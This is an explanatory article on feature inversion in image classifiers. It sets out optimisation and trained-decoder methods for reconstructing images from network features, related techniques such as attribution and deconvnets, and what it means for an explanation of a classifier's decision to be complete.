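# Feature inversion: images synthesised from neural-network features, and why they do not fully explain a decision

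## What is feature inversion, and when is an explanation complete?

Feature inversion is a technique for studying neural networks that recognise images. A researcher feeds a photograph to a trained network, records the numbers that one of its hidden layers computes, and synthesises a new image from those numbers. Any resemblance between the new image and the photograph must come from the recorded numbers or from assumptions built into the method about what photographs look like. Researchers use these images to study what information a layer holds, and sometimes offer them as part of an explanation of how the network works. How much of a decision these images can explain depends on how the network uses the numbers afterwards, and on what one expects from an explanation.

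### From a photograph to a class label

An image classifier takes a grid of pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained one with eight layers on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. One of their test pictures shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball.

The photograph enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 224 by 224 square. The first layer is convolutional and has 96 filters, each a small block of weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture. A filter whose weights resemble a slanting edge gives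 a large sum wherever the photograph has such an edge.

Next the network sets every negative sum to zero, a step called rectification. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value from each 3-by-3 neighbourhood and discards its exact position. After a further step that evens out contrast between the filters, the result is a grid of 55 by 55 positions with 96 values at each, or 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as in the input. This grid is called a feature map, its values are activations, and the 55-by-55 sheet belonging to a single filter is a channel, though many papers call each channel a feature map.

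Layers two to five apply similar operations to the feature map below them. The grid shrinks, and each value comes to depend on a larger piece of the photograph. At the top of the convolutional layers the grid is 6 by 6 with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers. Then come fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer below. The last of them produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

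$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here z_c is the logit of class c, and the sum is over all classes. The network's decision is the class with the highest probability, in this case "pomeranian".

Much of the early work on inversion used AlexNet, the 2012 network on which Zeiler and Fergus modelled theirs. Its convolutional layers are named conv1 to conv5, and its fully connected layers fc6 to fc8. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used a close copy that takes images 227 pixels wide. In that copy, each value in conv1 depends on a square of the image 11 pixels wide, and each value in conv5 on a square 163 pixels wide. Layers fc6 and fc7 hold 4,096 values each, and fc8 holds the 1,000 logits.

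Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the photograph into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. At that patch size, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. In every layer, attention mixes information between the tokens, so even a token in an early layer can depend on the whole photograph. The network computes its logits from an additional class token or from an average of the patch tokens. Each layer therefore represents the photograph as a set of tokens instead of the feature map that a convolutional layer would produce.

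### Splitting the network in two

To invert a layer, one first cuts the network there. Write x for the input image and Φ(x) for the features, meaning all the activations of the chosen layer for that image. Everything the network computes from that layer to its output is the readout, g. The whole network is then

$$f(x) = g(\Phi(x))$$

The researcher chooses where to cut the network. If the cut is at conv5, Φ covers the five convolutional layers and g contains the fully connected ones. If the cut is at fc8, Φ is nearly the entire network and g is only the softmax.

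Feature inversion involves only Φ. It starts from the features Φ(x₀) of a photograph x₀ and looks for images that could have produced them. Any input whose features equal or nearly equal the given ones is a preimage. There are usually many, because a layer can respond identically to photographs that differ in lighting or viewpoint. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore look for several preimages of the same features, adjusting an image until its features match while an image prior, here a penalty on unnatural-looking pixels, keeps it plausible. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to estimate the expected preimage, which is the average of all natural images that could have produced the features. Neither procedure uses the readout, so changing every weight above the cut would not change the pictures.

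### Related techniques

Activation maximisation also synthesises an image, but it has no source photograph to match. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a blank image I and adjusted its pixels, with the network's weights fixed, so as to raise the logit S_c of one class while keeping the pixel values small:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

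The constant λ sets how heavily large pixel values are penalised. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Their method shows what raises the score for Pomeranians in general, but it doesn't show anything about a particular Pomeranian.

Activation maximisation is technically close to inversion. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) puts both into one framework and changes only the term that involves the features. For inversion, this term is the squared distance between Φ(x) and the target features. For activation maximisation, it is an inner product that grows with the activation of the chosen unit.

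Attribution leaves the photograph as it is and assigns each part a share of responsibility for the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers giving each input value's contribution to the prediction, relative to a baseline input such as a black image. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is simpler and needs no baseline. They differentiate the class score with respect to every pixel and display the size of the derivative, using the largest of the pixel's three colour values. A small change to a pixel would alter the score most where the derivative is large. This calculation runs from the score back to the pixels, so it passes through g as well as Φ.

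The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, is harder to classify. Zeiler and Fergus use it to find the pattern in a photograph that caused a given activation. They run the photograph through the classifier and, at every max-pooling step, record the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood. They call these records switches. Then they pick one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and work back towards the pixels. At each layer they use the switches to put values back in their original positions, set negative values to zero, and apply the layer's filters, flipped. The result resembles a small piece of the original photograph.

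Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) list this procedure among the inversion methods in their survey, *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, because it turns features into an image. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, treat it separately. Mahendran and Vedaldi exclude it from inversion because the switches are extra information from intermediate layers, which the features under study do not contain. They say that deconvnets show how the network obtains an output, while inversion shows what information the output preserves. Dosovitskiy and Brox make the same distinction. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) notes that the switches tie the picture to one photograph, so the picture does not directly show what a unit has learned.

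There is also a case for calling the deconvnet an attribution method. Simonyan and colleagues showed that its backward pass matches the gradient computation except in how it handles rectification, and Sundararajan and colleagues discuss it alongside other attribution methods. Excluding it seems right when the goal is to find out what a layer holds, since an outline in a deconvnet picture may be in the correct place only because the switches determined its position.

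In their survey of work up to 2020, Fan and colleagues group inversion and activation maximisation under the heading of feature analysis. They write that these techniques apply to any neural network and give "qualitative insights on what kinds of features are learned". But they also find that the techniques lack a rigorous and unified understanding, and conclude that one therefore cannot use them to revise a model so that it becomes more interpretable. Visualisations have still helped engineers in other ways. Zeiler and Fergus noticed from visualisations of AlexNet's first two layers that the filters largely missed the middle range of detail and that the second layer showed artefacts from coarse sampling. They shrank the first layer's filters from 11 to 7 pixels and its step from 4 pixels to 2, and the classifier became more accurate. The visualisations helped them find flaws in the network's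 design but did not explain any single decision.

### What "complete" can mean

Researchers use the word "complete" for several different properties of an explanation. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) use it to mean that an explanation accurately describes how a system operates. They consider an explanation more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They contrast completeness with interpretability, which requires a description simple enough for a person to understand. A list of every weight and operation would be perfectly complete, but nobody could follow such a list for ResNet, a popular image classifier that has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about 10 billion operations on a single image.

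Gilpin and colleagues also separate explanations of processing from explanations of representation. Explanations of processing show why a particular input leads to a particular output, much as a trace records the steps of a running program. Feature inversion is an explanation of representation because it concerns what information the network contains, which Gilpin and colleagues compare to a program's data structures.

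Fan and colleagues instead use completeness to mean breadth. They think a good interpretation method should work for as many data instances and types of data as possible. A method could do this well and still explain little about each image.

In work on attribution, completeness is a rule of bookkeeping. Sundararajan and colleagues require the attributions to add up to the difference between the output at the input x and the output at the baseline x′. Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies the rule by adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

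$$a_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F(x' + t\,\Delta)\, dt, \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

Here Δ is the difference between the input and the baseline, ∂ᵢF is the derivative of the output F with respect to the i-th input value, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues show why the plain gradient is not enough with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attribution gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated gradients attribute that whole increase to x.

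However, more than one explanation can satisfy the rule. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while another method, from the economics of cost sharing, gives each variable one half. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

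Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the term to concepts, which in their work are directions in a layer's space of activations that ideally correspond to something a person can name, such as an animal's head. A set of concepts is complete if it suffices to recover the model's predictions. To measure this, they reduce the features of each image to concept scores v(x), train a small network r to map those scores back to features, and feed the result into the unchanged readout g. The completeness score compares the accuracy obtained in this way with the accuracy of the full network, after subtracting the accuracy a of random guessing from both:

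$$\eta = \frac{\sup_r \mathrm{acc}\big(g(r(v(x)))\big) - a}{\mathrm{acc}\big(f(x)\big) - a}$$

Their example uses m independent coin flips and a model that outputs 1 when the number of heads is odd. Somebody who knows all but one of the flips can only guess the output, so any m − 1 of the concepts score 0, while all m together score 1. One weakness is that the formula counts correct labels, not agreement with the original network. Two equally accurate classifiers can misclassify different photographs, so a score of 1 does not guarantee the same decision on each image.

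Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare outputs directly and treat the completeness of concepts and the completeness of attributions in one framework. They pair a set of concepts with a decoder that rebuilds the layer's features from them, and then prove a chain of bounds:

$$\text{model completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

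The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original features and the rebuilt ones. The fidelity error is the typical change in g's output when the rebuilt features replace the originals. The constant L limits how much g can magnify a difference in its input. The model completeness error is the smallest error that any permitted predictor could achieve from the concepts, even if that predictor doesn't resemble the network's own readout. If the decoder rebuilds the features exactly, the fidelity and model completeness errors are both zero.

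The gap between the sum of the attributions and the network's output is at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error. The additivity error is zero when the network computes the class score from the concepts using only weighted sums and constants. In these results, reconstruction means rebuilding features from concepts. The bounds do not cover feature inversion, which rebuilds an image from features.

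From here on, explanatory completeness is the extent to which an explanation lets someone derive the network's decision and predict how that decision would change with the input. This definition is close to that of Gilpin and colleagues, who also treat completeness as a matter of degree. For example, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph of the Pomeranian and recorded the most probable class at each position. The class remained "pomeranian" for most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. A highly complete explanation of the original decision would let someone work out both labels without running the network on the altered picture.

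## How does optimisation find an image that matches given features?

The most direct way to invert a layer is to guess an image, compute its features, and change the image to bring those features closer to the target. The image has more than a hundred thousand pixel values, too many to adjust by trial and error, but backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, can also calculate how to change every pixel at once.

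### Backpropagation to the input

In training, backpropagation calculates how the error at a network's output would change with each weight, working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that the same calculation can continue down to the input. He kept the weights fixed, chose an output pattern, and adjusted the input in small steps until the network produced that pattern.

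Williams's tiny test network read a window of three letters and gave the speech sound of the middle one. He had trained it on seven words, among them "car", "was" and "won". Run in reverse, it spelled words from their sounds, with about 50 adjustments for each sound. "Was" and "won" begin with the same two sounds, and after processing those the procedure arrived at "wos" in both cases, which was not in the training list. With the last sound, it then got the vowel right in both words. Williams noted that inversion problems are generally underdetermined. Many inputs can give the same output, so choosing between them requires a further rule, such as staying close to the starting guess.

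Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for any continuous multilayer network. They minimised the squared error between the network's output and a target, and found that the solution depended on the input from which the search began. They also recommended inversion for examining networks, which is now its main use.

Mahendran and Vedaldi use a very similar algorithm, but on a deep network and with an image prior, which the earlier methods lacked. Their AlexNet-type network takes 154,587 pixel values, while its last layer before the softmax has only 1,000. The prior matters because most of the inputs that would reproduce those 1,000 values do not look like photographs.

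### The objective

Write Φ₀ for the target features, Φ(x₀). Mahendran and Vedaldi look for the image x that minimises

$$E(x) = \frac{\lVert \Phi(\sigma x) - \Phi_0 \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert_2^2} + \lambda_\alpha R_\alpha(x) + \lambda_{V^\beta} R_{V^\beta}(x)$$

The first term measures the mismatch between the candidate's features and the target's. It is the sum of their squared differences, divided by the squared length of Φ₀. The division makes the term comparable across layers, whose activations differ greatly in number and size. An exact match scores 0, and an image whose features were all zero would score 1.

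The constant σ is the average length of a natural image, treated as a vector of pixel values. Multiplying x by σ lets x have a length of about 1 while the network still receives pixel values of the usual size. The image's overall scale barely affects most layers, but the first few add constants suited to the normal range of brightness to their sums, so an image on the wrong scale would give misleading features.

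The second term keeps pixel values within bounds. R_α adds up the absolute value of every pixel raised to the power α, after subtraction of the mean:

$$R_\alpha(x) = \sum_i |x_i|^\alpha, \qquad \alpha = 6$$

Because the exponent is 6, doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64, so moderate values add almost nothing to the penalty and extreme ones add a great deal. Mahendran and Vedaldi choose the multiplier λ_α so that the whole term comes to about 1 when most pixels sit at the edge of the normal range. The multiplier is large, 2.16 × 10⁸, because the pixels of an image of length 1 have tiny sixth powers.

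The third term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{V^\beta}(x) = \sum_{p} \left( h_p^2 + v_p^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

Here h_p is the difference between pixel p and the next pixel along the row, and v_p is the difference between p and the next pixel down the column. The formula combines the two into a slope, raises it to the power β and sums the results over all pixels and, for a colour image, over the three channels. With β = 1 this is the total-variation penalty, a standard tool in image processing that favours flat patches with sharp borders.

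When Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 1, their reconstructions contained "spikes", isolated dots of the wrong brightness. Subsampling causes these spikes, because max pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time make the features depend more strongly on some points of the image than on others. Suppose the brightness has to change by 10 units between two such points that are ten pixels apart. Under β = 1, a single jump of 10 adds 10 to the penalty, and so do ten steps of 1, so the penalty doesn't discourage a jump. In two dimensions it even encourages one, because a sharp change adds less to the penalty when the border around it is short. The penalty is therefore lowest for a small dot at the sampled point with a flat area around it.

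With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is 100, while the ten small steps still add up to a penalty of 10. The optimiser therefore spreads the change out, and the spikes disappear. But the outline of a real object is also a sudden jump in brightness, so β = 2 blurs true edges and the image looks washed out. An exponent below 1 would match the statistics of natural photographs better, but it makes the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 despite the blur.

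### From noise to a preimage

The search begins with an image of random noise, so everything specific to the photograph must come from Φ₀. The algorithm runs this image through the network as far as the chosen layer and computes E. With the weights fixed, it then backpropagates from that layer to the pixels to get the gradient ∇E, which gives the rate at which E would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Moving every pixel against its gradient lowers E.

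Mahendran and Vedaldi add momentum, a common device in training networks. The algorithm keeps a running total μ of the recent gradients and moves the image by that total:

$$\mu_{t+1} = m\,\mu_t - \eta_t \nabla E(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \mu_t$$

Here t counts the iterations, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and m is 0.9, so the influence of an old gradient shrinks by a tenth at every iteration. The steps grow when successive gradients point the same way, while gradients that point back and forth largely cancel. After a few hundred iterations at a fixed learning rate, Mahendran and Vedaldi reduce it tenfold and continue until the image settles. They then add back the average ImageNet image, because the network takes photographs with that average already subtracted.

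E is not convex, so it can have many local minima, and the one that gradient descent reaches can depend on where it starts. Mahendran and Vedaldi use this by restarting the search from different random noise to obtain further preimages. They compare these to see what the layer does not determine about the image.

This comparison is informative only if the images differ because the features allow it, not because some searches got stuck. Mahendran and Vedaldi checked this in their follow-up paper by reconstructing each of 24 photographs from 24 different starting points. Except under the strongest penalty, the standard deviation of the error across starts was about 0.02 or less, so hardly any search did much worse than the others. The restarts still don't sample all preimages evenly. They only produce images that gradient descent can reach from noise and that score well on the penalties, and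 a layer may treat many other images as equivalent.

The follow-up paper also changes the procedure to set a separate step size for each pixel, cap pixel values outright, and run for 300 iterations. It adds jitter, a technique from Google's "inceptionism" images that shifts the image by a small random amount before each forward pass. The early layers of a network skip positions, so some pixels would otherwise receive much less guidance than their neighbours. Jitter evens this out and gives crisper images. After the 300 iterations, Mahendran and Vedaldi turn jitter off and run another 50 with a smaller step, which slightly lowers the error.

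### How closely the features match

Before turning to deep networks, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the method on HOG descriptors, hand-designed features that record how strongly brightness changes in each of several directions within small cells of the image. They had to rebuild HOG as a convolutional network to compute its gradients. They compared the method with HOGgle, an earlier one that learns in advance how to map HOG descriptors back to images.

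They reconstructed 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and calculated the error of each reconstruction x* as

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \Phi(x^*) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert_2}{N_\Phi}$$

where N_Φ is the average distance between the features of two photographs in the set. An error of 100% would mean that the reconstruction's features were as far from the target as those of an unrelated photograph typically are. This scale differs from that of the objective, which squares the distance and divides it by the squared length of Φ₀, so one cannot compare the two directly.

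The average error was 28.1% for optimisation and 66.2% for HOGgle. HOGgle was faster, taking 2 to 3 seconds per image compared with 60 seconds for optimisation on the same processor. The follow-up paper, which used a revised algorithm and measured error on the objective's scale, reported 36.6% for optimisation and 60.1% for HOGgle.

Much of this advantage comes from the choice of measure. Optimisation, unlike HOGgle, directly reduces the distance between features. When Dosovitskiy and Brox compared pixels instead, the two methods were about equal, at 0.63 for optimisation and 0.61 for HOGgle.

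Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of the AlexNet-type network's 20 layers separately, counting every convolution, rectification (relu), pooling and contrast-evening step (norm) as a layer. They repeated this with three strengths of the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, each ten times the previous one. The table gives the average error in per cent, with their preferred strength for each layer in bold.

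| Layer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 5 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| relu1 | **11.3** | 22.4 | 45.2 |
| pool1 | **21.9** | 30.3 | 54.1 |
| norm1 | **20.3** | 28.2 | 48.1 |
| conv2 | **12.4** | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| relu2 | **12.9** | 17.4 | 32.8 |
| pool2 | 15.5 | **18.2** | 32.7 |
| norm2 | 15.9 | **18.4** | 32.4 |
| conv3 | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
| relu3 | 16.5 | **15.1** | 26.9 |
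| conv4 | 14.9 | **13.3** | 23.3 |
| relu4 | 13.8 | **14.0** | 23.9 |
| conv5 | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| relu5 | 15.6 | 13.9 | **20.1** |
| pool5 | 16.6 | 15.5 | **19.0** |
| fc6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| relu6 | 15.8 | 13.7 | **18.7** |
| fc7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
| relu7 | 10.5 | 10.8 | **15.5** |
| fc8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

With the preferred settings, the error exceeds 20% at only four of the 20 layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi were somewhat surprised to find that a deep network is not much harder to invert than HOG. The last layer, fc8, has the lowest error, at 8.5% even under the strongest penalty.

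Strengthening the penalty a hundredfold raises the error at conv1 from 10.0% to 40.8%, but at fc8 only from 5.3% to 8.5%. This is probably because conv1 responds to fine detail, which a strong penalty smooths away, whereas many different images, some of them smooth, produce nearly the same logits at fc8. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the images by eye as well as by error, because they wanted pictures that people could interpret. At every layer from conv5 upwards they preferred the strongest penalty, even though a weaker one matched the features better.

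The error compares features, not pixels, so the low error at fc8 means only that the search found an image with nearly the right 1,000 logits. Such an image can look very different from the original photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose this measure because they wanted to find images that differ from the photograph while having the same features, and an error based on pixels would have penalised those differences.

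The error also does not measure how much information a layer holds. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted two related hand-designed descriptors, dense SIFT and a version of HOG that divides each change in brightness between neighbouring directions instead of assigning it to a single one. The search matched both sets of features about equally well, with errors of 10.7% for HOG and 10.9% for SIFT, but the reconstructions from SIFT were much more detailed because its features determined more of the image.

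Whether an error of 10% or 20% is small enough depends on how it affects the rest of the network. In the follow-up paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi fed the reconstructions back into the network and compared the predicted classes with those for the original photographs. With a suitable penalty, the classes matched for more than 80% of the images in most cases, even for some very odd-looking reconstructions from deep layers. They took this as validation of the method, but it also means that a fairly close match in features sometimes came with a different decision.

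### Cost and requirements

Computing the gradients of Φ takes nearly all the time, because each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through every layer up to the one that produced the features. Mahendran and Vedaldi report a few seconds per image for shallow layers on an ordinary processor and a few minutes for deep ones, with a graphics processor about ten times faster. The search must also start again for each new set of features. Dosovitskiy and Brox report that it takes about 6 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with roughly 5 milliseconds for their decoder once trained.

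A stricter requirement is that the gradients exist and that the researcher can compute them. Local binary patterns, another hand-designed descriptor, are not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot invert them. Dosovitskiy and Brox give recordings from a real brain as a further example. For an image classifier, the gradients exist, but computing them by backpropagation requires access to the network's weights.

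### Optimisation in 2025 and 2026

The 2014 method is still in use with small changes. *Hypersolid* (2026), a study of learned image representations, optimises pixels by backpropagation with the network's weights frozen. It replaces the squared distance between features with the cosine distance, which depends on the direction of the feature vector and not on its length. It keeps a total-variation penalty, which sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, much like β = 1. The image starts 28 pixels wide and is enlarged in stages to 224, so that the coarse layout forms before the detail. Jitter shifts the image by up to 32 pixels.

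Instead of adjusting the image directly, the optimiser can adjust the weights of a second, untrained network that turns a fixed block of noise into an image. This method is called a deep image prior. The second network is convolutional and produces smooth, coherent images more readily than noisy ones, so its architecture replaces some of the effect of the penalty terms. The method needs no training photographs, but it can take many more steps. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) uses 20,000 steps to invert single tokens of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. It adds noise during the search in three stages, at strengths of 10, 2 and then 0.5.

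Some researchers prefer optimisation to trained decoders because it requires fewer assumptions. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, use it on the convolutional network VGG19, on DINOv2 and on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They argue that inversion will retrieve any information about the input that is present anywhere in the features, without a task-specific decoder. They add a deep image prior in their main experiments on images and report that their findings also hold without it. A good reconstruction that does not rely on a strong prior shows that the information was in the features, but a poor one may only mean that gradient descent stopped too early or settled on a poor solution.

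*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) also describes optimisation-based inversion as an important tool for probing learned representations, but uses it to study the geometry of CLIP's features rather than to produce images for people to interpret.

Shu (2026) makes the most direct criticism in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*. He ran the search from three random starts, and the resulting images matched the target features about equally well but only weakly resembled the photograph those features came from. He argues that matching the features cannot show what a feature picked out in a particular photograph, because the starting noise and the penalties partly determine which matching image the search produces. He also points out that the search uses the network's gradients at the candidate image, never at the photograph.

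Shu's alternative makes a single pass backwards through the network instead of searching for an image. The pass uses the derivatives at the original photograph. At each stage, a correction he calibrated beforehand on other images turns the backpropagated signal into an estimate of the activations at that stage.

His criticism is fair if the goal is to explain one photograph. It is weaker against Mahendran and Vedaldi, who wanted to see how much preimages of the same features can vary. His own method also relies on derivatives from the photograph as well as the features, and when he substitutes derivatives from a different photograph, the picture changes accordingly. Mahendran and Vedaldi did not count the deconvnet as inversion for a similar reason.

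All these methods need derivatives of the network. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) inverts features without them, for cases where a researcher can submit images to a network and receive features but cannot see its weights, its architecture or which layer the features come from. It collects pairs of images and features in advance and trains a separate model to map the features back to images.

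## How do trained decoders and generative models invert features?

Optimisation has to start again for every photograph. Another method trains a decoder on many photographs to predict each image from its features, while the network that produced the features stays fixed. Training is slow, but the finished decoder inverts new features in a single pass and never needs that network's gradients. Its images look very different from those found by optimisation, because a decoder trained on squared error learns to return an average of the images that could have produced the features.

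### Training on pairs of images and features

Dosovitskiy and Brox ran ImageNet's training photographs through AlexNet, recorded the features of one layer, and adjusted the weights w of a decoder d to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - d_w(\Phi(x_i)) \rVert_2^2$$

where x_i is the i-th photograph. They trained a separate decoder for each layer. The one for fc8 passes the 1,000 logits through three fully connected layers of 4,096 units and rearranges the result into a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 256 channels. Five "up-convolutional" layers then double the width and height of the grid in turn, ending with a colour image 128 pixels wide. To double a grid, the decoder replaces each value with a 2-by-2 block that has the value in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A convolution with 5-by-5 filters then fills in the gaps. Training took 15 passes through the dataset for shallow layers and 60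 for deep ones.

### Why squared error produces an average

Suppose that many photographs share the features φ. The decoder has to give the same output d for all of them, because φ is all it receives. Let m be the average of these photographs, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$m = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \varphi\,]$$

The expected squared error of the output d then splits into three terms:

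$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - d \rVert^2 \mid \varphi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - m \rVert^2 \mid \varphi\big] + 2\,(m - d)^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}[\,x - m \mid \varphi\,] + \lVert m - d \rVert^2$$

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term is the variance of the photographs around m, which the decoder cannot change. Only the last term depends on d, and it is smallest when d = m. The same holds for every possible φ, so the best decoder is

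$$d^*(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid \Phi(x) = \varphi\,]$$

This average is the expected preimage. A real decoder only approximates it, since it has a limited number of weights and training photographs.

A pixel might be black (0) in half of the photographs with features φ and white (1) in the other half. If the decoder outputs black, its squared error is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. White has the same average error. Mid-grey (0.5) is off by 0.5 every time, so its squared error is always 0.25. Training therefore favours grey, although none of the photographs has a grey pixel there.

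Blur arises in the same way. If the features indicate an edge between a black area and a white one, but leave ten equally likely positions for it, the average changes from black to white in ten equal steps. A sharp outline in an expected preimage means that nearly all the photographs with those features have an outline in that place. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much information a layer discards.

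The average also depends on which photographs are common. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to produce colour images from HOG descriptors of greyscale copies, which contain no colour. It often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, left parts of some people grey, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. An average would produce this pattern, because most things with the texture of grass are green, while clothes come in many colours that average to nearly grey. A grey patch may therefore indicate uncertainty, but a definite colour does not prove that the features contained it. More generally, Shu points out that a learned inverter's images depend jointly on the features and on the decoder's architecture and training data.

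An expected preimage is an average of preimages, and it may not be a preimage itself. If a pixel is black in one preimage and white in another, it is grey in their average, and the average has the wrong features if the network responds differently to grey. Training the decoder doesn't correct this, because the training objective compares pixels and never computes the features of the output.

### Error in pixels and error in features

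Dosovitskiy and Brox defined error as the distance in pixel values between a reconstruction and its photograph, divided by the average distance between two photographs in the test set. Their decoder for HOG had an error of 0.24, less than half that of optimisation or HOGgle. Their decoders for SIFT and local binary patterns had errors of 0.28 and 0.38.

Dosovitskiy and Brox note that this result was expected, because they had trained the decoder to minimise pixel error, while optimisation minimises feature error. Neither measure is right for every purpose. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt by the width of a stripe produces a very large pixel error, although a layer that tolerates small shifts would compute almost the same features. Pixel error also favours blurry images. For AlexNet's lower layers, optimisation gave somewhat sharper images than the decoder but a much higher pixel error,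 because the colours and the positions of small details were slightly off.

A high pixel error could also mean that the decoder is too weak to recover what the features contain. To check this, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the same architectures again but let AlexNet's weights change too, which turned the pair into an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The autoencoder's images were much better for the higher layers, and almost perfect from conv5. A decoder of this design can therefore produce a detailed image when the features contain the detail, and the gap between the errors with fixed and retrained AlexNet weights estimates how much AlexNet discards because it was trained to classify. However, the autoencoder reconstructed images better from conv4 than from conv1, and Dosovitskiy and Brox think this is partly because a deeper decoder can learn a better image prior. Scores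 for different layers therefore partly reflect differences between the decoders.

The decoder's practical advantage is speed. It takes about 5 milliseconds per image, so it can invert about 1,200 sets of features in the time one search takes. Researchers still train such decoders. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* (2026) trains a lightweight one on the frozen features of CLIP and three other image encoders, and uses the quality of the reconstructions to compare how much information each encoder retains.

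### Inverting one stage at a time

Training a separate decoder for every layer takes a lot of computation when the network is large. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) divide the network into stages and train one inverse module for each. The module for stage j is trained, again with squared error, to predict the features of stage j − 1 from those of stage j. The module for the first stage predicts the image. To invert a deep stage, Rathjens and colleagues run its features through that stage's module and then through each earlier module, back to the first.

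The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose the network has p parameters in n equal stages, and each decoder is as large as the part of the network that it inverts. Separate decoders then need

$$\frac{p}{n}\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{(n+1)\,p}{2}$$

parameters in total, whereas the modules need only p. With four stages, the separate decoders are two and a half times as large.

Rathjens and colleagues measured the actual saving on several transformers. They divided DETR, which finds and labels the objects in a photograph, into four stages. DETR has a convolutional network in front of its transformer. Swin is a classifier whose feature maps shrink from stage to stage, like those of a convolutional network.

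| Network | Parameters, separate decoders | Parameters, modules | Minutes per epoch, separate decoders | Minutes per epoch, modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 358 million | 96 million | 114 | 51 |
| Swin | 149 million | 87 million | 550 | 245 |
| Vision transformer | 87 million | 86 million | 473 | 377 |

The plain vision transformer gains little because it has only two stages here, and the first is just a small linear map that turns each patch into a token. This map has an exact inverse, but Rathjens and colleagues still trained a small network to invert it, because the exact inverse magnified errors in the features predicted by the module above. They could also reuse modules, because successive transformer layers often have the same shape. A module trained on one layer still gave recognisable images from neighbouring layers, although the quality fell with distance.

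Chaining the modules raises the pixel error. At Swin's last stage, the mean squared error was 0.029 for the modules and 0.018 for a decoder trained end to end. But when Rathjens and colleagues had Swin classify the reconstructions, it labelled 46% of the modules' images correctly and only 17% of the decoder's. For the vision transformer, the figure was 60% for both methods, and the decoder trained end to end did better on every other measure.

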